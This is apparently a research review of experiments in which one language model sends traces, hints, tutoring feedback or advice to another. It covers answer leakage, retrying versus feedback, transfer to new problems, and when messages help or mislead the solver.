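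Even these 494 cases probably overstate the help, because the solver gets several chances to succeed. Suppose it solves a problem in 40% of attempts without any message, and passes if at least three of five tries are right. It then fails 68% of the time when shown none of the trace. If the answer leaks at 70% of the trace, the solver is tested at six points between zero and the leak, and it has a 90% chance of passing at least once even if the trace is useless. Average accuracy generally rose as solvers saw more of the trace, which is better evidence that the trace helps because repeated chances do not explain it.

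Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, reduced the role of luck by selecting problems that a solver got right at most once in eight attempts. They placed the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace at the start of the solver's reasoning and let the solver continue from there. On maths problems that all ten solvers had failed, none solved more than 9.2%. When each solver was given the problems it had failed itself, success rates ranged from about 20% to 35%. Scores on coding problems were higher, but most of the guidance there already contained the answer. So a partial trace helps solvers with some problems they can rarely do alone, but much less with the hardest ones. The 88.11% on AIME is consistent with this because it is a share of the successes, not of all the problems.

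### Agreement as a signal to stop

If solvers can succeed before the sender has finished, the sender could stop early and generate less text. In practice nobody knows the right answer at that point, so Cheng and colleagues tried stopping when all the solvers gave the same answer, or when they gave the same answer at two points in a row. The results for four solvers on AIME were as follows.

| Solver's mode and stopping rule | Accuracy relative to the sender | Share of the trace used |
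|---|---|---|
| At once, agreement at one point | −11.9 points | 68% |
| At once, agreement at two points | +1.5 points | 82% |
| Continuing, agreement at one point | −3.3 points | 60% |
| Continuing, agreement at two points | −0.7 points | 74% |

Waiting for a second agreement made the answers much more reliable, largely because the sender had usually leaked the answer by then. On AIME, 67% of single agreements came after the leak, compared with 92% of repeated ones. For solvers that answer at once, a program that detected when the sender had declared an answer might do nearly as well.

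The savings cover only the sender's text. Checking one point takes 20 answers from the four solvers, and each answer includes fresh reasoning if the solvers are allowed to continue. The method therefore makes sense only when the sender is far more expensive to run than the solvers. Cheng and colleagues simulated the stopping on finished traces and did not measure the total cost.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they have all read the same text. In *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?*, a language model first removed explicit answers from the traces. Sharing a trace still raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66% on a test of medical calculations. Average accuracy was 29% with an empty trace and never exceeded 40% with a shared one. Much of the extra agreement was therefore on wrong answers.

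### How the answer format affects the score

Solvers that must answer at once may fail on problems they could solve if allowed to continue. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, showed this with models reading the beginnings of their own traces, so an unfamiliar writing style could not be the problem. Given the first 10% of a trace, Qwen3-32B answered 34% of 500 MATH problems correctly when it had to answer at once. When it could continue, it solved 70% of the problems in at least three-quarters of its attempts. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, it answered 50 at once, but gave the correct answer, −50, in all eight continuations. Wang and Zhu took this as a sign that the model knew the answer before it could say it. But Qwen3-32B solves 82% of these problems from scratch, and they did not repeat the test with none of the trace, so it may have worked out the answer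 while continuing.

Either way, the format can change which message looks better. Here is an invented example for one solver.

| Message | Answering at once | Continuing to reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% |
| Suggests a good method | 12% | 60% |
| States the answer | 95% | 95% |

Suggesting a method gains 2 points in the first format and 20 in the second, while stating the answer gains 85 in the first and 55 in the second. A researcher who used only the first format would conclude that suggesting a method barely helps. The second format lets the solver continue, which reveals the benefit of useful advice but also raises the no-message score, leaving less room for any message to help. The safest comparison uses both formats, measures gains in each against its own no-message score, and reports results separately for messages that leak the answer.

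It is uncertain how far the AIME results apply to explanations written for a reader. Cheng and colleagues used open models with at most 20 billion parameters, and the sender was always stronger than the solver. The senders were also writing for themselves, so the answer naturally came near the end, whereas an explanation can set out the whole method in its opening lines. A model that solves problems well also does not necessarily produce useful traces. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 senders that Roytburg and colleagues tested, but it ranked eleventh in helpfulness.

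The format also matters in Choi and colleagues' experiment because most solvers had no room to develop a hint. If naming a solver led the sender to choose a method that suited that solver better, the score would barely have reflected this.

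## Tutor models: hints, disclosed solutions and lasting improvement

In most of the experiments so far, the sender wrote its message without seeing the solver's attempt. A tutor can read the attempt first and respond to what went wrong. Researchers have simulated this with one language model as the tutor and another as the student. The tutor's message is usually a hint, a short explanation meant to get the student past a particular difficulty.

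The sender's goal may be for the solver to get this problem right, to do better on the next one, or to do some of the work. These goals conflict. Giving the solver only the answer lets it get this problem right, but leaves it no work to do and is unlikely to help it with the next one.

| Goal | Score that measures it | Result for a bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solve this problem | Change in accuracy on the same problem | Close to the maximum |
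| Solve the next problem | Change in accuracy on a new problem, with no new hint | Probably about zero |
| Leave the solver some work | How much of the solution the hint discloses | The worst possible |

### Stepping in while the solver works

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) let the sender choose when to interrupt. The solver, Qwen2.5-7B, first attempted 1,500 problems alone, made up of 500 pieces of faulty code (45% solved), 500 MATH problems (70%) and 500 brain teasers such as riddles and word puzzles (14%). Four senders (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2) were given the correct solution and read the solver's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the sender could wait or write a single message, and the solver then continued from that point. In a second condition, called Oracle, the sender saw the whole attempt and whether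 it had succeeded before deciding whether and where to interrupt.

In the standard condition, senders interrupted 90% of attempts, on average 18% of the way through. On code and brain teasers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B interrupted nearly every attempt, usually after the first 50 characters. An attempt rarely contains a mistake to correct after ten words, so these messages were effectively explanations written in advance. Across all three domains, the same two senders interrupted at least 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

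Teo and colleagues defined immediate helpfulness as the share of interrupted attempts that messages repaired minus the share they spoiled. In the standard condition, messages repaired 25.5% and spoiled 5.4%, a net gain of about 20 percentage points. In the Oracle condition, the net gain was 30 points, and messages spoiled only 1.2%. But Oracle senders interrupted only 54% of attempts, nearly all of them failures, while standard senders interrupted 90%. Out of 100 attempts, the standard condition added about 18 right answers (90 × 0.20) and the Oracle condition about 16 (54 × 0.30). Knowing the outcome made interruptions more useful and avoided needless ones, but it did not lead to more solved problems overall. The researchers had to leave out 23% of Oracle messages, mostly because they could not locate where the sender wanted to interrupt, and the Oracle estimate assumes these would have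 worked as well as the rest.

### How much people and models give away

Teo and colleagues also recruited 50 people to act as senders, 25 in each condition. Each person could see the solutions and handled six attempts at brain teasers from a set of 30. In the standard condition, people interrupted 74% of attempts, on average about three-quarters of the way through. The models interrupted 94% of attempts at the same puzzles, about a quarter of the way through.

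GPT-5.2 then sorted the messages into 12 categories according to how much of the solution they disclosed.

| What the message disclosed | People, standard | Models, standard | People, Oracle | Models, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| Answer without a full explanation | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Nearly the whole solution | 29.7% | 45.1% | 14.3% | 51.2% |
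| The key idea | 27.0% | 31.0% | 18.5% | 29.3% |
| Any of the other eight categories | 32.4% | 4.5% | 55.4% | 4.3% |

The difference in full solutions is the least certain of these results. People wrote only 111 messages in the standard condition, so 5.4% is six messages, and the smaller difference in the Oracle condition could easily be chance. The difference in near-solutions is more convincing, especially in the Oracle condition. People often just told the solver whether it was on the right path, which the models never did.

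Early interruption cannot fully explain why models disclosed so much of the solution. Oracle senders had read the whole attempt and could respond to a specific mistake, yet half their messages gave nearly the whole solution.

In one puzzle, BEETROOT turns into YOURSELF a few letters at a time, and the solver has to name the advice this gives. The answer is "be true to yourself", because "beetroot" sounds like "be true to". After seeing 50 characters of the solver's reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote a hint explaining that BEETROOT should be heard as "be true to" and that YOURSELF stays as it is. A person who had read much more of the reasoning hinted at the same trick by suggesting that the solver say the phrase out loud, but left the solver to work out what it sounded like.

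The senders' instructions were to teach "effectively and efficiently" and did not forbid revealing the answer. The 14.2% therefore reflects how these models behave when nobody tells them to hold back. The researchers also tried a prompt that asked GPT-5.2 to guide the solver towards independent reasoning on code problems. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 interrupted just as often and as early, but the researchers reported no disclosure rates. GPT-5.2 also labelled some messages it had written itself, so human labels would be a useful check.

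Teo and colleagues repeated the standard condition but made the solver answer immediately after the message, which gives another measure of how much work was left. In maths this reduced the benefit, so the solver must have had useful work left to do. On brain teasers helpfulness hardly changed, falling from 30 points to 27, and on code it rose from 17 to 24. The messages about code may often have contained the repair, and further reasoning sometimes led the solver away from it.

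### Feedback or just another try?

A simpler simulation gives the solver a hint after a wrong answer and lets it try again. Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, did this with 250 school maths problems in each of 11 languages. The sender, Llama-3.3-70B or the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, saw the problem, the wrong attempt and the correct answer. The solver was Mistral-7B or Aya-8B. Their score was a relative gain:

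student gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / accuracy before × 100

Student gain measures relative improvement, so a solver that rises from 10% to 15% has a gain of 50%, despite improving by only 5 percentage points. When accuracy starts very low, a few extra right answers can produce a very large gain. This may explain some erratic results for Mistral-7B in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. With the solver's instructions in English, the larger sender's English hints produced an average gain of 46%, while translations of the same hints produced only 7%. But hints that the sender wrote directly in the problem's language produced 43%. Tonga and colleagues concluded that English hints generally worked best, but these figures do not show that language alone made the difference.

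The solver retried only the problems it had got wrong, so its accuracy could not fall. Some of the gain may also have come from the second attempt itself, and the experiment had no condition in which the solver retried without a hint.

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*. They tested 13 models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, each as both sender and solver. The problems were olympiad maths, competitive programming, linguistics puzzles and ARC-AGI1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Solvers had up to ten attempts, and a program checked each one. After a wrong attempt, the sender had to point out the most important mistake without giving the final answer.

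The table shows how much accuracy rose between the first attempt and the tenth, in percentage points.

| Problems | Retrying without feedback | Feedback from the solver itself | Feedback from the best sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguistics | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone achieved about half as much as feedback from the best sender. Even without feedback, the solver learned from each request to try again that its last answer was wrong. The figures in the last column are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best sender for each solver after seeing the results on the same problems. But the advantage over retrying is large enough that good feedback almost certainly helped.

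Cupiał and colleagues found that the solver's identity explained 77% to 96% of the variation in improvement between sender-solver pairs, and the sender's only 1% to 12%. They concluded that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck. However, the improvement they analysed includes whatever the solver could achieve by retrying without feedback. On olympiad maths, Qwen3.5-27B improved more in total than Llama-8B but gained far less from feedback. Qwen improved by 49.6 points without feedback and by 59.0 with its best sender, a difference of 9.4. Llama improved by 15.2 points without feedback and by 40.8 with its best sender, a difference of 25.6.

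The choice of sender also mattered more than those percentages suggest. For a given solver, final accuracy with the best and worst senders differed by an average of 9 to 16 points, depending on the type of problem. In 29% to 41% of comparisons between two senders, the one that was worse at solving the problems was the more helpful tutor.

In the main experiment, senders had neither the correct answer nor a worked solution, though they did see test results for code and error reports for grid puzzles. The researchers also tested giving senders more information, using four Gemma 4 models. On linguistics puzzles, giving the sender the answer raised the solvers' final accuracy from 19.5% to 46.3%. On olympiad maths, giving the sender a full solution helped no more than giving it the answer alone. Average accuracy over the ten attempts was 42.8% when the sender had neither, 47.5% when it had the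 answer and 47.1% when it had the full solution.

Senders appear to have leaked answers too rarely to explain most of the large improvement on linguistics puzzles. Cupiał and colleagues had another model audit the feedback given to the solver, Gemma 4 26B, on maths and linguistics problems. The judge found confidential information that "trivially helped" the solver in at most 5% of messages. Leaks were more common when the sender had the answer or solution.

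The 5% rate is per message, and a solver could receive up to nine messages on one problem. If each message had an independent 5% chance of leaking, 37% of nine-message exchanges would contain at least one leak. The judge's standard may also have been fairly lenient. In one exchange about a grid puzzle, which was outside the audit, GPT-OSS-120B listed the exact rotation for each of the four parts of the answer. The solver still had to draw the grid but no longer had to find the rule, which is the main challenge in such puzzles.

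### Why leakage rates differ so much

Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, applied two leakage measures to the same hints. They had 18 models write four hints for each of 1,000 science questions, with instructions not to reveal the answer. For Mistral-Small-24B's hints, a search for the exact answer found leaks in 2.2% of cases, while a judge model that read the question, answer and hints found that they revealed "too much information" in 38.2%.

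In an invented example, pens come in packs of three for £2, and the solver has to work out how much 12 pens cost. The solver multiplies 12 by 2 and answers £24. The sender replies, "Twelve pens make four packs, and each pack costs £2."

| Measure | What it counts | Likely result for this hint |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The answer, 8, appears in the hint | No leak |
| Judge's verdict | The hint reveals too much | Leak, if the judge is strict |
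| Graded scale | How much of the solution the hint discloses | Nearly the whole solution |

The solver only has to multiply four by two, and an exact-match check cannot detect this. A judge can recognise that the remaining step is trivial, but its verdict depends on how much help it counts as leakage. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI tutors treat different groups of students fairly, defines leakage to include key intermediate results, so "four packs" would qualify. A graded scale avoids a single cut-off and distinguishes this hint from one that only says "look at the price again".

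Tonga and colleagues used an exact match to detect leaks and found rates of up to about 2% for the larger sender and 8% for the smaller one. They divided the number of leaking hints by the total number of problems, although the sender wrote hints only for problems the solver had got wrong. If the solver had solved half the problems at the start, the rate per hint would be twice as high. They also told their senders not to reveal the answer, whereas the senders in the experiment with interruptions had no such instruction. The 2% and 14.2% rates therefore reflect different instructions, denominators and definitions of a leak.

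Neither automatic measure agreed well with human readers. Jangra and Muresan had 41 people take a science quiz with hints and report which hints gave the answer away. The exact match detected only 7.5% of the hints that people reported, and the judge detected 18.3%. When the exact match flagged a hint, people agreed 83% of the time, compared with 27% for the judge. In a question about which atom the Bohr model works for, one hint was that it is the first element in the periodic table. People considered this a giveaway, but the exact match missed it because the hint didn't contain the word "hydrogen". A reader who didn't know the periodic table would still have had to look it up, so whether a hint leaks the answer can depend on what the solver knows.

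To measure how useful the hints were, Jangra and Muresan gave them to another model, Gemma-2-9B. Information gain is the rise in that model's answer score, the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in order, in its reply. Qwen3-0.6B had the highest information gain for a full set of hints written in advance, at 0.51, but it stated the exact answer in 57% of cases. Mistral-Small-24B scored 0.43 and stated the exact answer in only 2.2%. Across the 18 models, information gain and leakage had a correlation above 0.7, so choosing a sender by information gain alone would tend to favor models that give answers away. Information gain also did not predict which hints people found informative (the correlation was about −0.1).

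### Does the help last?

Few studies test whether tutoring helps with later problems. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* covers 88 studies of AI tutoring. Ten measured learning in people, and only one tested transfer to new material or memory after a delay.

Teo and colleagues tested transfer in their simulated student. They used 100 problems from each domain, each paired with a new problem that required the same skill. The solver attempted the new problem in three ways: with no context, with its original attempt at the old problem in its prompt, and with the interrupted attempt, the sender's message and its revised answer. The prompt also told it whether its old answer had been right. The generalisation score is

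G = accuracy on new problems with the earlier attempt − accuracy without it

| Earlier material in the prompt | Code | Maths | Brain teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver's own attempt | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| The attempt with the sender's message | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.04 |

A score of +0.04 means four more right answers per 100 new problems. None of these changes was statistically significant. The difference between the rows is what the sender's help added beyond the effect of having seen a related problem, and it was one percentage point or less in every domain.

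The test could have missed a modest benefit. Suppose one sender's messages changed 12 of the 100 new problems from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. G would be +0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to +0.13. Teo and colleagues suggested that the messages were too specific to the original problem. Calculating G separately for messages that disclosed the solution and messages that gave a general method could test this. A single earlier problem may also be too little to learn from, since the explained examples that helped LLaMA-7B with new questions in 2023 came in larger sets.

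A sender can produce lasting improvement when it writes for future tasks from the start. In *Teaching the Harness*, Liu and Wu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write reusable instructions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which worked as an agent with tools and a limit of ten rounds of actions. The sender studied the solver's failures on practice tasks, guessed their causes and tested its guesses, for example by enlarging an inventory to see when the solver ran out of actions. It then wrote general procedures, which were not allowed to copy answers to particular tasks. The researchers kept a procedure only if it improved the solver's results on further practice tasks.

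On new tasks of the same kinds, the solver succeeded 75.0% of the time without procedures and 86.5% with them. With a sender that saw failed attempts but did not build up a picture of the solver's weaknesses, it succeeded 81.0% of the time. Building up that picture gave better results in all four runs, by 0.8 to 10 points. When the saved procedures were tested without the sender, the average gains ranged from 5.6 to 11.1 points.

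One task required restocking every item that had fallen below a certain level. The simpler sender wrote Qwen3-8B a procedure for checking the items one by one, and the solver failed every time. The other sender told it to retrieve all the stock levels in one query, and it succeeded 92% of the time. The first procedure was sensible, but this solver could not carry it out in only ten rounds of actions.

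Liu and Wu also had two solvers swap procedures, a test missing from the experiments on named solvers and personalised explanations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did better with its own procedures than with the other's, which is strong evidence of tailoring. The benefit was small for arithmetic word problems, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate rose from 80.2% to 84.4%, compared with 86.5% using the simpler sender's procedures. Knowing the solver's weaknesses seems to have helped mainly when the solver was wasting actions or losing track of a task.

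## When a message leaves the solver worse off

LLaMA-65B answered fewer StrategyQA questions correctly when LLaMA-7B's explanations replaced its own reasoning. Even solvers that keep their own reasoning often do worse after a bad message, although they should be able to ignore it and do as well as before. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, tried to work out when a message helps, when it does harm and where the benefit is lost.

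Their solvers were agents partway through a task, such as repairing software or looking up the weather. At each step the solver had to choose a target (such as a file or a tool) and an action (such as "edit" or "read"), and it scored only if both were right. The sender had seen more of the task than the solver, including other files, earlier attempts and tool output. Xie and colleagues compared three conditions: the solver working alone, the solver with a message of at most 128 tokens, and the solver with everything the sender had seen but no message.

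### Gain and burden

A message can give the solver something useful. It also gives the solver more to read, misunderstand or wrongly believe. Xie and colleagues define the value of a message as the gain available from it minus the extra burden it creates, which they call the protocol tax. To separate the two, they compare the actual solver with the best possible solver that has the same limitations:

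available gain = best possible error without the message − best possible error with it

burden = (actual error − best possible error) with the message − (actual error − best possible error) without it

value = available gain − burden

Here is an invented example.

| | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible error | 25% | 10% |
| Actual error | 30% | 35% |
| Distance from the best | 5 points | 25 points |

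The available gain is 25 − 10 = 15 points and the burden is 25 − 5 = 20 points, so the value is −5 points, which equals the change in the solver's accuracy, from 70% to 65%. In most experiments, "gain" means that change, but Xie and colleagues use it for the 15 points that a better solver of the same kind could have obtained.

They assume that the best possible solver can always ignore the message, so the available gain is never negative and all harm counts as burden. Burden therefore includes both a long message that confuses the solver and a clear one that is false.

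The formula is true by definition, since the best possible errors cancel out and leave only the change in actual error. It can predict whether a message will help only if someone can estimate its two parts separately, and nobody knows the best possible error of a language model. Xie and colleagues used a rough substitute for the gain, based on whether the solver's output was right, half right or wrong with and without the message. This substitute is a doubtful measure because it put 74% of steps in the highest band on BFCL, a test of choosing the right software function. In the main results, the solver was right on 98% of BFCL steps without any message, so almost none had room to improve.

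### A complete message that the solver cannot use

A message is Bayes-sufficient if an ideal reader could recover from it everything in the full context that matters for the decision. Xie and colleagues proved that such a message can still be nearly useless to a limited solver. A small version of their proof uses the numbers from 0 to 7. The solver must say whether a number is large, meaning 4 or more, and all it can do is compare what it sees with one cut-off. If it sees the number itself, it is always right. Now suppose the sender uses this code:

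| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Large? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An ideal reader would notice that odd messages mean large numbers. The solver can't test whether a message is odd, and wherever it puts its cut-off, it gets at least three of the eight wrong. As the list gets longer, its error rate approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

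Language models can tell odd from even, so the proof does not show how much the form of a message matters to them. To measure this, Xie and colleagues replaced plain words such as "edit" with indirect labels for the same things. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points on τ-bench (customer service tasks), 6.0 on ContextBench (finding the relevant code in a large project) and 3.5 on ToolSandbox (using software tools). It did not change on BFCL.

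A larger reasoning budget can make up for a message that is hard to decode. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, had a program send a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in a compact code, from which Qwen3.5-27B had to read one entry. The solver got 22 of 25 cases right with 4,096 tokens for reasoning and all 25 with 32,768. It also got all 25 when the program was told which entry was needed and sent only that one. Missing information cannot explain the three errors, because the coded message contained the whole table, but three errors are too few to estimate a failure rate.

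### Three places where help is lost

Xie and colleagues followed useful information from the sender's context to the message, then to the solver's internal picture of the task, and finally to its action. The message can fail to help because the sender leaves information out (externalization), the solver does not take in what the message contains (absorption), or the solver takes it in but still acts wrongly (action closure).

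A sender can leave out the crucial fact without writing anything false. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which was delivered. If each agent reports only its estimate of the chance that the order and delivery match, both report 50% regardless of which connector they saw. In a harder version with three specifications to compare, combining such estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

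Xie and colleagues measured each loss as a drop in information about the right next step. Picking one file out of eight takes 3 bits of information. Suppose the sender's context contains all 3 bits, the message 2.5, the solver's internal picture 2.0 and its action 1.2. The losses are then

(3 − 2.5) + (2.5 − 2.0) + (2.0 − 1.2) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.8 bits

If the message affects the action only through the internal picture, no loss can be negative, because a later stage cannot recover information that an earlier one dropped. However, a solver can keep all the information and still be wrong. If it always chose the wrong one of two files, it would fail every time but lose no information by this measure, since anyone watching could work out the right file from its choice.

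When the same message is replayed to several solvers, whatever the sender left out is missing for all of them, so any difference between their results must come from how they took in the message or acted on it. Xie and colleagues did this on ContextBench with messages from DeepSeek-V3.1. They couldn't observe what a solver had understood, so they checked whether its output named the right target and, if so, the right action.

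| Solver | Right target | Right action, when the target was right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 98.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8% | 98.9% | 72.8% |
| Llama-70B | 71.4% | 99.7% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.7% | 92.6% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5 | 74.1% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 61.3% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The columns cover slightly different sets of steps, so the product of the first two does not always equal the third. GLM-5 named the right target as often as any other solver but chose the wrong action nearly half the time. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than a model more than 40 times its size.

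Many of these wrong actions look reasonable, though. In one case the message recommended editing a file in Astropy, an astronomy program. Qwen3.5-9B chose to edit it, while GLM-5 chose to read it, explaining that it needed to see the existing code before fixing it. Many programmers would do the same, but only "edit" counted as correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, Qwen3.5-9B working alone named the right file about 90% of the time but scored zero in the main results, because it always chose to read or run a test first. Letting the solvers finish the task would show whether reading first did any harm.

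### Good and bad advice

The main experiment used Qwen3.5-9B as the solver. The stronger sender was a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, except on SWE-bench Lite, where it was a Qwen coding model. The matched sender was Qwen3.5-9B itself, with access to the wider context.

| Benchmark | Solver alone | Full context | Message from the stronger sender | Message from the matched sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
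| ContextBench | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| RepoBench (code completion) | 64.2% | 82.3% | 83.3% | 74.6% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 0.0% | 5.2% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| τ-bench | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| ToolSandbox | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| BFCL | 98.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 91.0% |

The stronger sender's messages raised the solver's accuracy on ContextBench by 14 points and lowered it on ToolSandbox by 24. A larger set of 2,390 steps confirmed the ContextBench gain, with a rise of 17.1 points (95% interval 14.2 to 20.1). ToolSandbox had only 72 steps, of which the solver got 64 right alone and 47 with the messages.

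On ContextBench, the full context hurt the solver's score far more than any message did. It averaged about 24,000 tokens, but length does not fully explain the drop. On the 100 steps where the input stayed below about 8,200 tokens, the solver scored 28% with the full context and 61% on its own.

The messages in this experiment were closer to bare answers than to explanations. The sender named a target and an action, then added a sentence or so of justification. The solver followed both recommendations in 402 of the 404 ContextBench messages that reached the length limit. Its accuracy with a message was therefore almost the same as the sender's, and the message helped whenever the sender was more accurate than the solver would have been alone.

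A sender's message helped the solver in one case and misled it in another. The first involved a bug in Django, a web framework, where deleting a record caused an error. On its own, the solver chose a plausible but wrong file. The sender had seen the rest of the code and named the right file, and the solver then chose it. In the second case, a user asked for the current temperature. On its own, the solver correctly named the weather tool. The sender argued that the tool had already run and that the solver should read its stored messages, and the solver followed this wrong advice.

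The harm on ToolSandbox therefore seems to come more from bad advice than from messages that are hard to read. Xie and colleagues also took 20 hard ToolSandbox steps and showed three OpenAI solvers more and more of the Qwen sender's messages. Average accuracy fell from 88% with the first 4 tokens to 25% with all 128. They deliberately favoured steps where the sender had failed, so the drop exaggerates the typical harm, but a drop would be expected if the solvers followed the advice once they could read it.

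Other experiments confirm that solvers give up right answers too easily. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five solvers from different families the evidence they needed to answer questions or write database queries, then added another model's answer and reasoning. The solvers got 2,667 cases right alone, but got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong after seeing the message. For the worst combination of solver and benchmark, the share was 32%. In 77 of the 82 errors that Gong and colleagues checked, the solver had adopted the sender's wrong answer. Describing the message as unverified tool output rather than a teammate's work made no clear difference, and telling the solver to give priority to its evidence didn't help either.

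Across all cases where solvers had their own evidence, messages changed accuracy by −0.6 points on average (95% interval −4.1 to 3.3), because the answers they corrected nearly offset the ones they spoiled. Even messages with a wrong conclusion sometimes helped. On 87 questions that the sender Kimi-K2.6 got wrong, its messages raised the solver's score by 19 points on the 69 that the solver could not answer alone and lowered it by 23 points on the other 18. Most of the wrong messages that helped mentioned the right answer somewhere in the reasoning, so the solver may have used the useful steps or just picked out a better candidate.

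One remedy is to send a message only when the solver needs one. Xie and colleagues built a program that chose between sending nothing, a message or the full context. On 300 ContextBench steps, it reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for never sending a message and 78.7% for always sending one. It used about half as many tokens as always sending. Removing the program's estimate of burden changed none of its 300 choices. On ToolSandbox, it skipped the sender on all 36 steps and got every one right, while always sending a message got 81% right.

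### When a stronger sender is worth having

Replacing the matched sender with the stronger one raised accuracy by 21 points on ContextBench and lowered it by 26 on ToolSandbox. A stronger sender may know more, but it may also write messages that the solver finds harder to use. The upgrade is worthwhile if

extra available gain > extra burden

Xie and colleagues argue that the benefit of a better sender depends on how much the solver lacks. If the solver can already do the task, a better sender has little to add. They assume that the net benefit of upgrading the sender is negative when the solver lacks little and positive when it lacks a lot, and that it changes smoothly and crosses zero only once. These assumptions directly imply a single threshold above which upgrading helps, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether they are true.

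They tested it by using the solver's unaided accuracy as a sign of how little it lacked. Across 22 combinations of solver and benchmark, the best straight line was

change in accuracy from upgrading = 0.286 − 0.449 × unaided accuracy

which crosses zero at an unaided accuracy of 64%. With 41 combinations the crossing was at 63%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 71%. Of the 38 combinations where upgrading made any difference, 34 fitted a single crossing.

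The line predicts results on individual tasks poorly. ContextBench and RepoBench are almost exactly at the crossing, so upgrading the sender should have made no difference, but it raised accuracy by 21 and 9 points, respectively. On τ-bench, the line predicts a rise of 22 points, but accuracy fell by 3. The largest gain, 52 points on SWE-bench Lite, barely tests sender strength because most of the matched sender's messages were empty. Leaving out that benchmark moved the crossing only slightly, to 62%.

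With GPT-5.4 as the sender, all six OpenAI solvers improved on both benchmarks. They gained 14 to 29 points on ContextBench. On ToolSandbox, where the Qwen solver had got worse with its stronger sender, they rose from between 65% and 80% to at least 99%. Xie and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the solver as well as the task. However, the sender had changed too, and some of the same OpenAI solvers did badly with the Qwen sender's messages on the hard ToolSandbox steps. Much of the difference between the model families may therefore come from the quality of the advice.

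Three of the OpenAI solvers also received messages written by another copy of the same model.

| Solver | ContextBench: own model as sender | ContextBench: GPT-5.4 as sender | ToolSandbox: own model as sender | ToolSandbox: GPT-5.4 as sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.7% | 78.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 87.3% | 78.3% | 96.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.7% | 78.7% | 91.3% | 100% |

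Here the stronger sender did worse on ContextBench and better on ToolSandbox, the reverse of the Qwen result. Five of the six comparisons also go against the fitted threshold. How much the solver lacks probably matters, but the sender's accuracy on the particular task seems to matter more, and a model's general strength does not determine that accuracy.

### Short hints with the problem in view

A hint that doesn't solve the problem should be easier to ignore than a recommended answer. Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, tested such hints as a baseline for a method that passes a model's internal states instead of text. The solver, Qwen3.5-4B, saw the original maths problem and a note from the sender, and could then reason at length. The sender was either a larger Qwen3.5 model or GLM-5.3-Flash, which is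 from a different family. A hint gave the key idea, a relevant formula or a useful first step. A longer note of about 300 tokens set out what the problem asked, the conditions, the relevant concepts and likely mistakes. In both cases the sender was told not to calculate anything or reveal the answer.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The solver alone scored 85.7% on 500 MATH problems (MATH500) and 58.6% on AIME.

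| Sender and type of note | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, hint | +0.4 (−1.3 to 2.1) | +2.9 (−0.1 to 5.8) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hint | +1.5 (−0.2 to 3.2) | +2.0 (−1.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, longer note | +1.7 (0.3 to 3.1) | +3.2 (0.6 to 5.7) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, longer note | +2.4 (0.9 to 3.8) | +5.2 (3.1 to 7.5) |

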